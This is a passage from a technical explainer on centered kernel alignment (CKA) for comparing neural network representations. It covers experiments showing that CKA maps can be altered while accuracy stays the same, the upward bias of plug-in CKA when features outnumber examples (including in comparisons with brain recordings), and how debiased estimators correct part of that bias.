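The target maps could also be arbitrary pictures, and the team drew a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The trained networks produced maps that closely resembled these pictures, and the networks' accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. Braun and colleagues later manipulated the activations themselves. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change the predicted class of any image in the training set.

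### Wide networks with the maps of thin ones

Davari and colleagues also ran a more practical test on the blocks of near-identical layers that appear in the CKA maps of large networks. They took ResNet-34 networks two, four and five times the usual width and used the thin network's map as the target. The blocks disappeared, and the wide networks' maps became nearly identical to the target.

| Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
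|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target) | 93.7% | not changed |
| 2 | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 93.2% |

The wide networks' maps still resembled the thin network's when the team recomputed CKA on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of microscope images unlike those used in training.

The same experiment with VGG, another convolutional design, gives stronger evidence that a network's map does not determine its accuracy. The thin VGG network had an accuracy of 85.9 per cent, and one ten times as wide had 92.3 per cent. After the wide network was trained towards the thin network's map, the two maps were very similar, but the wide network's accuracy was still 92.0 per cent, about six points higher than the thin network's.

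### How the optimiser changed the activations

The loss function specified the target scores but not how to reach them. To see what had happened, Davari and colleagues took the network in which they had raised every score and plotted the first two principal components of its last hidden layer. The representations of a group of images from a single class had moved far from all the others in one direction.

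Their theorem describes this kind of displacement, although the training did not use the theorem. The displacement also raises CKA between layers, in the same way as the dominant images in large ResNets do. The network can still label the displaced images correctly if the direction of displacement has little effect on the output.

### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

Two networks can have similar accuracy and still behave differently. Networks with 85.9 and 85.4 per cent accuracy could agree on almost every image, but if they misclassified entirely different images, they would disagree on 28.7 per cent of them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the manipulation as leaving functional similarity almost unaffected, but the published results give accuracies, not how often the original and modified networks disagree.

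The distillation loss gives some reassurance because it compares outputs directly. But the team set its temperature to 0.2, and under the usual definition a temperature below 1 gives more weight to the most likely class and less to the rest. The loss therefore tests mainly whether the networks choose the same class. In a variant, the team replaced distillation with ordinary training on the correct labels, which does not train the network to reproduce the original's mistakes. Accuracy was again between 85.4 and 85.6 per cent.

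Davari and colleagues also tested the modified networks on photographs corrupted with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The original network averaged 66.0 per cent accuracy, and the three modified networks averaged 65.7, 66.0 and 65.5 per cent. These results make a large hidden change in behaviour less likely, though average accuracies don't show whether the networks gave the same answer for each image.

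*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, compares them with differences in accuracy and with stricter measures of behaviour, including disagreement (the share of inputs on which two models choose different classes) and the divergence between the models' output probabilities. The unused, rescaled and copied neurons are better evidence than any of these accuracy tests for the narrower claim that CKA can change while behaviour stays exactly the same, because the outputs are equal by construction.

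### Irrelevant activity in recurrent networks

A related problem arises when researchers want networks to differ. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step and carry their activations forward, on tasks from neuroscience. To find new solutions to each task, they penalized similarity to a network they had already trained. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network could keep the old solution and lower the score by adding irrelevant activity.

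Their calculation starts with a representation X of P examples and N features that contains only k independent signals, where k is much smaller than N and P. A second representation Y contains the same signals, up to a rotation, and fills the remaining d = N − k features with random noise of standard deviation σ. When N, P and σ are all large, the noise dominates both the numerator of CKA and the second factor of the denominator, which gives

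$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\frac{\sigma^2d\,\lVert X\rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2d\sqrt P\,\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F}=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{P}}\le\sqrt{\frac{k}{P}},$$

where γ is the participation ratio of X, which can't exceed k. With 3 signals and 3,000 examples, the score is at most about 0.03, although Y contains everything that X does. Even this small value comes from chance correlations in a finite sample.

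The approximation treats the noise in different examples as uncorrelated and equally strong, which requires many more noise features than examples. With fewer noise features, the same calculation gives an even lower score. The noise does not need to be very strong either. Suppose that a network has 128 features, as theirs did, and that three of them carry signals of variance 1. With unlimited examples, CKA is

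$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{3+125\,\sigma^4}}.$$

Noise with half the standard deviation of the signals lowers the score to 0.53, and noise of equal standard deviation lowers it to 0.15.

A linear regression can still predict X from Y perfectly by giving the noise features zero weight. The next layer of a network could do the same. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used this regression as their penalty. They did not train networks with a CKA penalty, so their result shows that the loophole exists but not that training would lead a network to use it.

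Their networks could also behave differently despite succeeding at the same task. On a task that required remembering an angle, one alternative network was much more accurate than the standard ones when the noise was high and the memory period long, but much less accurate when the memory period was short.

### High scores without similar function

CKA can also be high between networks that do different things, even when no one has deliberately manipulated the score. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained, label-memorising and untrained networks, whether the networks started from the same random weights or from different ones.

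The differences in filters and classifier accuracy mentioned earlier were already present in the first two layers, so a high CKA did not mean that the features were equally useful for the task.

Two networks can have a score of 1 in every hidden layer and still compute different functions, because their output weights may differ. For example, swapping the output weights for cats and dogs leaves all the hidden activations unchanged but makes the network label cats as dogs. Braun and colleagues prove that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with the same representation.

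### How much of this freedom ordinary training uses

Davari and colleagues' optimisation shows that a network can be trained to produce almost any CKA map, but not how often networks produce such maps without being trained to. The blocks in the CKA maps of large ResNets are one case where dominant examples arise without such optimisation. Other evidence suggests that ordinary training limits how much CKA can vary without a change in what the network does.

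Braun and colleagues studied one such restriction mathematically. In a network with input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, suppose that small random errors affect the weights themselves. With suitably scaled errors, the expected loss depends on

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where X here holds the inputs, with one column per example. The first term is the total size of the hidden activations. An unused neuron increases this term without helping with the task, so it makes the network less robust. The solutions that minimise the sum all have the same Gram matrix, which the training data determine completely. CKA between any two of them is therefore 1.

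Good accuracy on new data does not impose the same restriction, nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. In tests on eight networks trained to recognise digits, versions with unused, rescaled or copied neurons were as accurate as the originals without noise, but lost accuracy faster as noise in the weights increased. Copied neurons did less harm than the other two changes. Penalties on large weights may also favour compact solutions, but not necessarily the same ones. In the linear theory, minimising the weights and minimising the activations lead to different Gram matrices unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

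Networks trained on the same task often develop similar activity. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks per task, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On a task that required adding up one of two input streams, linear regression could predict each network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. Their CKA scores could still be low, because linear regression can compensate for differences in scale that affect CKA.

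*Contravariance Theory* proves that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without redundant units, and their final representations match up to a linear map, then their earlier layers must generally match too, down to individual units. Unequal scaling and copied units can still lower CKA between the networks. The theory does not establish whether real networks or brains are close enough to this minimal form for the result to apply.

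Two ordinary models can have a low CKA score even when a readout can recover similar information from each. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models that learn from the arrangement of atoms in crystals. Two of them, with similar designs and training, had a CKA above 0.8 at their final layers. A transformer-based model had a CKA below 0.4 with each of the other three, although the study describes the information a readout could recover as similar across the models. The architectures differ, so the low scores may reflect real differences in how the models compute as well as variation that doesn't affect their outputs.

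### Geometry is what CKA was designed to measure

Davari and colleagues call for caution with linear CKA, especially when researchers do not know or control how a model was produced, as with many downloaded pretrained models. They say they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it.

CKA was designed to compare geometry, and moving a group of examples far from the rest changes the geometry. A low score after a large displacement is therefore correct as a measure of geometry, but it does not show that the network now does something different.

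The mathematical link between geometry and function concerns possible readouts rather than the network's own. The earlier derivation by Harvey and colleagues equates CKA with the average agreement between linear readouts trained on random targets. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) describes a similar interpretation for the distance between two centered Gram matrices, an unnormalised relative of CKA. A group of displaced examples affects the average because it makes some targets much easier to read out, but the displacement does not affect the network's output if the next layer gives its direction no weight.

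Among ordinary models, CKA often varies with behaviour. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had vision models pick the odd one out of three images, and found that agreement between models' choices correlated highly with their linear CKA. Each model's choices were computed from similarities within its own representation, so the method itself produces some of the correlation. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured behaviour separately, in interactions between models. It reports consistent trends between CKA and behaviour for both linear and RBF kernels, with and without debiasing.

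How closely CKA follows behaviour may depend on which models researchers include. *Contravariance Theory* cites Bo et al. (2024), who found that CKA followed behaviour more closely than linear regression did. Their collection included many networks with random filters and poor performance. *Contravariance Theory* predicts the opposite result among models that all do a hard task well, because most of the remaining differences in CKA would then be irrelevant to the task. Nobody had tested this prediction when the paper appeared in August 2026.

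Model stitching tests function more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and measure how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared this with CKA on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also repeated both measurements on artificial images, generated so that the first network would represent them the same way as the real test images. On these images, CKA could differ significantly from the functional similarity that stitching measured.

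## Why do unrelated representations look similar when features outnumber examples?

With only two examples, any two representations have a plug-in CKA of exactly 1, as long as the two examples differ in each. Centering puts the examples at opposite points, so every centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 1 even if one representation comes from a trained network and the other is a table of random numbers. Adding examples lowers the score for unrelated representations, but it stays substantial until the examples greatly outnumber the directions along which the representations vary.

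### Where the chance score comes from

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an example's inner product with itself, which is a sum of squares and so always positive. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two examples, and if they are unrelated, its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. With p features of variance 1, the diagonal entries are around p, while the others are typically around √p in size. When p is large, the Gram matrices of two unrelated representations both have much larger entries on the diagonal than off it, so the cosine between them is high. Geometrically, random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so two sets of them have about the same shape.

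To work out the expected score, let X have n examples and p features, let Y have the same n examples and q features, and let every entry be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Centering makes almost no difference here, so the derivation omits it.

1. A diagonal entry of K is a sum of p squares. Its average is p, and the average of its square is p(p + 2).
2. An off-diagonal entry of K is a sum of p products of independent numbers. Its average is 0, and the average of its square is p.
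3. K has n diagonal entries and n(n − 1) others, so its squared entries add up to np(p + 2) + n(n − 1)p = np(p + n + 1) on average. The same holds for L, with q in place of p.
4. In the entrywise product of K and L, the off-diagonal terms average 0 and each diagonal term averages pq, which gives a total of npq.

Dividing the total in step 4 by the square root of the two totals in step 3 gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{npq}{\sqrt{np(p+n+1)\;nq(q+n+1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+n+1}}.$$

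This is the approximation that Smilde, Kiers and colleagues (2009), in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, derived for the RV coefficient, which is the same quantity as linear CKA. Murphy and colleagues quote it in the form

$$\frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\left(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\right)\left(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\right)}},$$

where N is the number of examples and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of features. Cancelling a factor of P₁P₂ turns one form into the other.

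If both representations have P features, the formula reduces to P/(P + N + 1). Two unrelated representations with 500 examples and 4,096 features each should score 4,096/4,597, or about 0.89. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix also account for about 89 per cent of the sum of its squared entries. With 1,024 examples and 1,024 features, the expected score is about 0.50.

The score approaches 1 only if both representations have many more features than examples. With 1,024 examples, if the first representation stays at 1,024 features while the second's feature count grows without limit, the second square root approaches 1 but the first stays at √0.50, so the score levels off at about 0.71.

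The feature form of CKA leads to the same conclusion. It adds up squared covariances, which can't be negative, so the small chance covariances between unrelated features don't cancel. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that for independent, uncorrelated features of variance 1, the sum averages pq/(n − 1). With p = q = 4,096 features and n = 500 examples, nearly 17 million squared covariances add up to about 33,600 on average.

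### Unequal variances

Real features differ in variance and correlate with one another. The derivation still works for normally distributed data if λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. The average diagonal entry is then $\sum\lambda_i$, and the average square of an off-diagonal entry is $\sum\lambda_i^2$. Following the same steps gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_X}{\gamma_X+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_Y}{\gamma_Y+n+1}},$$

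where $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the population participation ratios. The effective number of dimensions has taken the place of the number of features. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but statisticians published an exact version of it long ago.

The exact version follows from the earlier decomposition of CKA into principal components. Suppose someone shuffles the rows of Y, so that each example in X is paired with a random example in Y. The variances stay the same, and the squared correlation between any component of X and any component of Y averages exactly 1/(n − 1). Putting this value into the double sum gives an average score of

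$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1},$$

with participation ratios computed from the sample itself. Josse and Holmes credit this result to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues (1995). It does not assume normal distributions. A centered sample of n examples can vary along at most n − 1 directions, so neither participation ratio can exceed n − 1, and the average reaches 1 only if both samples spread their variance evenly over all of those directions. Two examples have just one direction, which is why they always score 1.

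A dominant direction lowers the participation ratio, which lowers the chance score. The table applies the population formula to two representations, each with 500 examples and 4,096 features. In each, one feature has the standard deviation shown in the first column and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for two representations that share only that feature, with unlimited examples.

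| Standard deviation of one feature | Participation ratio | Chance score, nothing shared | Population CKA, only that feature shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.89 | under 0.001 |
| 8 | 2,112 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 123 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.01 | over 0.99 |

A large outlier dimension therefore almost eliminates the chance score, but it also raises the score of representations that share it. Removing the outlier brings the chance score back. In the last row, dropping the feature with a standard deviation of 50 would raise the score of two unrelated representations from 0.01 to 0.89. Standardising the features has a similar effect, so plug-in CKA needs many more examples after either remedy.

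Real layers usually fall between these extremes. With 500 examples, the participation ratios of 23 to 113 mentioned earlier for Pythia and Qwen models would give chance scores of roughly 0.05 to 0.2, far lower than expected from the models' feature counts. Keeping the chance score below 0.05 requires about 19 examples per effective dimension, or about 1,900 examples for a participation ratio of 100 and about 78,000 for 4,096 features of equal variance.

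### How consistent the chance score is

Chance scores also vary remarkably little from one unrelated pair to the next. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, averages over every possible rotation of one representation's components relative to the other's. The mean is the same as for shuffled rows, and the variance is

$$\frac{2\,(n-1-\gamma_X)(n-1-\gamma_Y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}.$$

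For 500 examples and 4,096 features of equal variance, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so almost every unrelated pair would score between 0.890 and 0.892. A researcher who repeated the comparison with new random seeds would get nearly the same high score each time and could easily mistake that consistency for strong evidence of similarity.

Related representations get inflated scores too. If two normally distributed representations have the same participation ratio and a population CKA of ρ, then including their true covariances in the derivation gives

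$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{plug-in}}\approx b+(1-b)\,\rho,\qquad b=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n+1}.$$

The plug-in score is a weighted average of 1 and the population value, where the weight on 1 is the chance score b. When b = 0.89, unrelated representations score about 0.89, identical ones score 1, and a pair with a population CKA of 0.5 scores about 0.95.

Josse and Holmes describe a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues created pairs of matrices with 20 examples and 100 features each, then gradually increased the correlation between the two matrices in each pair. The RV coefficient showed this compression, rising only from 0.85 to 0.99. The formula gives a chance score of 0.83 for matrices of this size.

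### Earlier warnings and the modified RV coefficient

Biologists noticed the problem before researchers used CKA on neural networks. According to *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* (Yao, Zhang and Zou, 2020), Smilde and colleagues found that the RV coefficient was high in almost every comparison in a study of gene activity, which had far more measurements per sample than samples. *Resampling-Based Approaches to Study Variation in Morphological Modularity* (2013), a paper on biological shape, drew samples of different sizes from one real dataset and found that the average RV coefficient fell as the samples grew, most steeply below 100 specimens. It warned against comparing coefficients from samples of different sizes.

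Smilde and colleagues proposed the modified RV coefficient, or RV2, which sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices (each example's product with itself) to zero before computing the cosine. The remaining terms can be positive or negative, so the coefficient can be negative, and for unrelated data they mostly cancel. In the simulation with 20 examples, RV2 stayed around 0 for unrelated matrices and varied between 0 and 1 as the correlation increased.

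Josse and Holmes note that Mayer and colleagues (2011) found a remaining bias in the modified coefficient. Centering is one source, because subtracting the sample means makes the off-diagonal entries of both Gram matrices slightly negative on average, which makes their products positive on average. With 500 examples and 4,096 features of equal variance, the modified coefficient for unrelated representations therefore averages about 0.016 instead of 0. Debiased CKA also corrects for the centering.

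Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019) brought this warning to neural network research in the same year that CKA was introduced. In *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, they pointed out that the RV coefficient tends to 1 even for random matrices when there are too few observations for the number of dimensions. They instead used RV2 to compare speech-recognition networks with nine convolutional and three fully connected layers, based on activations for an hour of speech from 60 people. They still found the expected patterns with RV2. For example, they initialised one network with the weights of a network trained on Dutch, then trained it on English while freezing its layers one by one from the bottom. Its early layers remained closer to the Dutch network than to one trained only on English.

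The problem also affects distance correlation, a measure that can detect nonlinear relations. Josse and Holmes describe a finding that it tends to 1 for independent data as the number of dimensions grows.

### Random matrices and brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues tested how much the bias affects comparisons of networks with brains. Brain recordings are expensive, so researchers often have many measurements for few stimuli.

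Murphy and colleagues first compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had the same number of examples but between 10 and 250,000 features. Plug-in CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA and RV2 stayed near zero. By the approximation, the plug-in score should rise from about 0.07 at 10 features to 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The fixed matrix keeps the score from going much above 0.71 in this design, although the paper says that random data can drive plug-in CKA to its maximum.

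They then used recordings from the THINGS project, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. The fMRI data covered 720 images and three participants, with 12 visual regions per participant. The MEG data covered 1,854 images, and they used three of the four participants and the 39 sensors at the back of the head. They compared both datasets with the layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The designers of CORnet-S modelled its stages on areas of the visual system.

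Each comparison had three conditions. In the matched condition, each row of brain data belonged to the same image as the corresponding row of network activations. In the shuffled condition, the team permuted the rows of brain data. In the random condition, they replaced the brain data with a random matrix of the same size. They averaged the shuffled and random results over five repetitions per participant. The table shows the main comparison, which used the primary visual cortex (V1) for fMRI and the average signal from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the image appeared for MEG.

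| Brain data | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | high with both networks | zero |
| Shuffled fMRI or MEG | increased over the layers | zero |
| Matched fMRI | slightly higher than shuffled | small but positive |
| Matched MEG | the same as shuffled | no positive alignment |

Most of the plug-in score remained after shuffling, when each brain response was paired with the wrong image, and so did the increase over the layers. The plug-in scores alone could therefore have misled a researcher into concluding that both networks process images much as the brain does, and increasingly so in later layers. The brain data and the number of images were the same for every layer, so by the exact formula for shuffled rows, the shuffled score could change on average only with the participation ratio of the network's activations.

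The formula also offers a simple explanation for why Murphy and colleagues got different plug-in scores from shuffled brain data and random data, even when the random data had the same mean and standard deviation for each voxel or sensor as the recordings. Neighbouring voxels tend to respond together, which lowers the participation ratio. Shuffling the rows preserves these correlations, while drawing each voxel's values independently removes them. Murphy and colleagues suggest that plug-in CKA responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain responses, but no further sensitivity to such a pattern is needed to explain the result, because the brain data affects the average shuffled score only through its participation ratio.

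The size of a brain region can distort comparisons in the same way. V1 had 997 voxels on average, while the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had only 112. For random data of these sizes and 720 images, the brain side of the approximation contributes a factor of 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. V1 would score about twice as high against any layer just because it has more voxels. For MEG, the number of features depends on the time window. The 39 sensors at one time step contribute a factor of 0.14, but keeping ten time steps separate gives 390 features and a factor of 0.42.

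Across nine regions and all the layers of ResNet18, plug-in CKA was only slightly higher for matched data than for shuffled data. Only debiased CKA reproduced the earlier finding that early visual regions align best with early layers and later regions with later layers. The debiased values were small. Where they were positive, the matched plug-in score exceeded the shuffled one by roughly the debiased value, as expected from the weighted average when the chance score is low.

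In a further test, the team shuffled a growing share of the images. For V1 and the first layers of ResNet18, alignment fell gradually as more rows were mismatched. For the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, neither version of CKA changed, because there was no detectable alignment before the shuffling.

The MEG recordings and the networks may still have something in common, despite the lack of alignment. Murphy and colleagues cleaned the signal with one method, and they expect that more data or better processing would make alignment easier to detect.

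### Added noise in a language model

The same bias can affect studies of language models, even those that use a thousand examples. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They averaged its final-layer activations over the 128 tokens it generated for each caption and compared these averages with the vision model DINOv2's representations of the actual images. Debiased CKA was 0.41, higher than for any single token position. Averaging activations over the prompt tokens instead gave 0.18.

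Averaging reduces noise, so Wang and colleagues checked whether noise reduction alone could raise the score. They added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the averaged representation, 100 times, and measured alignment with the correct image–caption pairs and with shuffled pairs. Noise lowered debiased CKA for the correct pairs, while for shuffled pairs it stayed centred on its value without noise. They report that plug-in CKA increased when they added noise or shuffled the pairs, although neither change makes the representations more alike.

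Noise in every direction spreads the variance more evenly, which raises the participation ratio and therefore, by the formula above, the score for shuffled pairs. For example, if both representations started with a ratio of 20, their chance score with 1,024 examples would be about 0.02. Noise that raised one ratio to 1,500 would increase the chance score to about 0.11. With the correct pairs, noise also weakens the real agreement, so the plug-in score can rise or fall.

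Shuffling alone does not change either participation ratio and should, on average, lower plug-in CKA to the chance score. The increase for shuffled pairs therefore probably came from the noise, which the team also added in that condition.

Like noise, a wider layer can raise the participation ratio, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* warns that larger models may look more alike simply because they have more features.

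## What do debiased estimators correct, and what do they leave?

Debiased CKA removes the inflation that comes from having too few examples, so unrelated representations score about 0 however many features they have. It estimates the same population value as plug-in CKA, so a shared high-variance feature or a group of unusual examples can still determine the score. It is also too low when the features are only a sample of a larger population, as in most brain recordings.

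### Song and colleagues' estimator

The usual debiased CKA uses an unbiased estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues first published in 2007. According to Murphy and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to CKA in an updated version of their paper.

The estimator starts from a way of writing population HSIC with uncentered kernels. If $x_1$ to $x_4$ are independent examples, then

$$\mathcal H=\mathbb E[k(x_1,x_2)\,l(x_1,x_2)]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x_1,x_2)\,l(x_1,x_3)]+\mathbb E[k(x_1,x_2)]\,\mathbb E[l(x_3,x_4)].$$

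The first expectation involves two different examples, the second involves three and the last involves four. The plug-in estimate averages over every combination of examples, including those in which one example fills two places. Song and colleagues average only over combinations of different examples. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The estimator, as Chun and colleagues give it, is

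$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

- The first term adds up the entrywise products of the two Gram matrices, without the products of examples with themselves.
- The second term multiplies each example's row total in $\tilde K$ by its row total in $\tilde L$ and adds up the results. Subtracting it removes agreement that arises only because some examples have large inner products with all the others.
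- The third term multiplies the grand totals of the two matrices, and adds back what the second term subtracts twice.

The last two terms do the centering. Centering the features beforehand does not change the result, because the row and column effects of a constant offset cancel exactly. The formula needs at least four examples, since n(n − 3) is zero when n = 3.

Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values, the one in the numerator and the two in the denominator. A case with four examples shows how the score can be negative. Suppose that X has one feature with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and Y has one feature with values 1, −1, 1 and −1. The features are uncorrelated, so plug-in CKA is 0. For the debiased version:

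1. The off-diagonal entrywise products of the two Gram matrices add up to −4.
2. Every row total is −1 in both matrices, so the second term is −(2/2) × 4 = −4.
3. Both grand totals are −4, so the third term is 16/6, or 8/3.
4. The sum is −16/3, and dividing by n(n − 3) = 4 gives an HSIC of −4/3.
5. The same steps give 8/3 for each representation's HSIC with itself, so debiased CKA is −0.5.

A negative score means that the representations agree less than randomly paired representations would on average, not that they are opposites. For example, suppose X and Y each group four examples into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, and shuffling the rows of Y produces each equally often. The grouping that matches X scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the average is exactly 0. The plug-in scores for the same groupings are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3. The debiased average over all shuffles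 is exactly zero for any two representations, because shuffling doesn't change the denominator and the debiased numerators cancel. Any positive scores must therefore be offset by negative ones.

Kornblith and colleagues used an equivalent formula from Székely and Rizzo (2014) that is numerically more stable. If $r_i$ is the total of row i of $\tilde K$ and s is the grand total, each off-diagonal entry becomes

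$$\tilde K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{s}{(n-1)(n-2)},$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. The sum of the entrywise products of two such matrices, divided by n(n − 3), is Song and colleagues' estimate. Debiased CKA is therefore still a cosine between two matrices, which is why it lies between −1 and 1, the range that Murphy and colleagues give. Nguyen and colleagues describe their version as a score between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula prevents negative values.

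Removing the diagonals also removes the misleading consistency of plug-in chance scores, which arises because the self-products push them all towards 1. For unrelated, normally distributed representations, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n, whatever the number of features. With 500 examples that is about 0.003, roughly ten times the spread of the plug-in scores for 4,096 features of equal variance.

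### Why the ratio is still biased, and how minibatches help

Each of the three HSIC estimates is right on average, but the CKA computed from them need not be, because it divides by the square roots of two of them. Suppose one of those two is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so its average is the correct value, 2. The average of 1/√1 and 1/√3 is 0.79, but the correct value is 1/√2, or 0.71.

Chun and colleagues work out the size of this bias with a second-order expansion. Let A be the true HSIC between the two representations, let B and C be their true HSICs with themselves, and let hats mark the estimates. As a fraction of the true CKA, the bias is about

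$$\frac38\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat B}{B^2}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat C}{C^2}\right)-\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,\hat B)}{AB}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,\hat C)}{AC}\right)+\frac14\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat B,\hat C)}{BC}.$$

The terms have different signs, so the bias can be positive or negative. When the two representations are identical, the three estimates are equal, the terms cancel, and debiased CKA is exactly 1 in every sample. Otherwise, the variances and covariances shrink as the number of examples grows, so the bias does too.

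Averaging the HSIC estimates from several samples before dividing reduces this bias too. Nguyen and colleagues do this with minibatches, small groups of examples that fit in memory together. For k minibatches with activations $X_i$ and $Y_i$, and with $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ standing for Song and colleagues' estimator, their score is

$$\frac{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X_i,Y_i)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X_i,X_i)}\,\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(Y_i,Y_i)}}.$$

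Averaging the minibatches' CKA scores can give a very different answer from averaging their HSICs first. Suppose that all three HSICs are 1 in one minibatch, and that in another the HSIC between the representations is 0 and each representation's HSIC with itself is 9. The CKA scores are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Averaging the HSICs first gives 0.5/5 = 0.1, because the minibatch with more variance counts for more, as it would if all the examples were in one sample. Averaging the scores also leaves the bias of the ratio in place however many minibatches there are, whereas averaging the HSICs over k minibatches makes it shrink in proportion to 1/k.

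This works only if the HSIC estimates are themselves unbiased. In the plug-in version, self-products inflate the score in every minibatch, and using more minibatches does not remove the inflation. With minibatches of 256 and a participation ratio of 100, unrelated representations would score about 0.28 regardless of the number of minibatches. Nguyen and colleagues note that with the unbiased version, the score converges to the same value for any batch size. Convergence may take several passes through the data. One pass through 10,000 test images in minibatches of 256 compares only about 2.6 per cent of all image pairs, so the team accumulated the HSIC values over ten passes.

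### What debiasing does to outliers

Whether debiasing removes an outlier's effect depends on whether other examples are displaced in the same direction. If a single example moves a distance c in a direction orthogonal to all the examples, its inner products with the others stay the same and its inner product with itself grows by c². This changes only a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, which the debiased estimator sets to zero, so debiased CKA does not change.

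If two examples move together in that direction, their inner product with each other also grows by c². That entry is off the diagonal, so it stays in the calculation. For a small group of m examples that moves a distance of s times the root-mean-square length of the examples, debiased CKA between the original and the altered copy is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma s^4\,m(m-1)/n^2}}.$$

Plug-in CKA has m² in place of m(m − 1). The table gives the scores for 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 100.

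| Distance moved | One example, plug-in | One example, debiased | Two examples, debiased | 100 examples, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | over 0.99 | 1 | over 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |

A second outlier next to the first therefore undoes the protection. Moving a group of 1 per cent of the examples by about three times the usual length is enough to lower the score to 0.71.

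A single outlier can also still affect debiased CKA if it moves along a direction in which the other examples vary, because its inner products with them then change too. If the variance is spread equally over 100 directions and the example moves along one of them, debiased CKA is about $1/\sqrt{1+2s^2/n}$. At 100 times the usual length this is 0.58, which is better than the plug-in score of 0.10 but far from 1.

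These calculations explain why blocks of near-identical layers appeared in large ResNets even though both studies of the blocks used the debiased estimator. The dominant images came in groups whose activations pointed in similar directions, so there were large values both on and off the diagonal. Small minibatches don't remove the effect either, because the many that contain at most one dominant image are offset on average by those that contain two or more. The same reasoning applies to the massive activations of language models, since a sample from many texts contains many first tokens.

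Debiasing cannot remove the effect of a shared high-variance feature, because that feature dominates the population value too. In the earlier example, two representations share only one of their 4,096 features. With 500 examples and a standard deviation of 8 for the shared feature, the plug-in CKA is about 0.90 and the debiased CKA is about 0.50, which is the population value. With a standard deviation of 20, both estimates and the population value are about 0.98.

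### The bias from observing only some features

Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is too low when recordings cover only a small fraction of a region's neurons, even with unlimited examples. An electrode array in the visual cortex, for example, records from a few hundred sites in a region with many millions of neurons.

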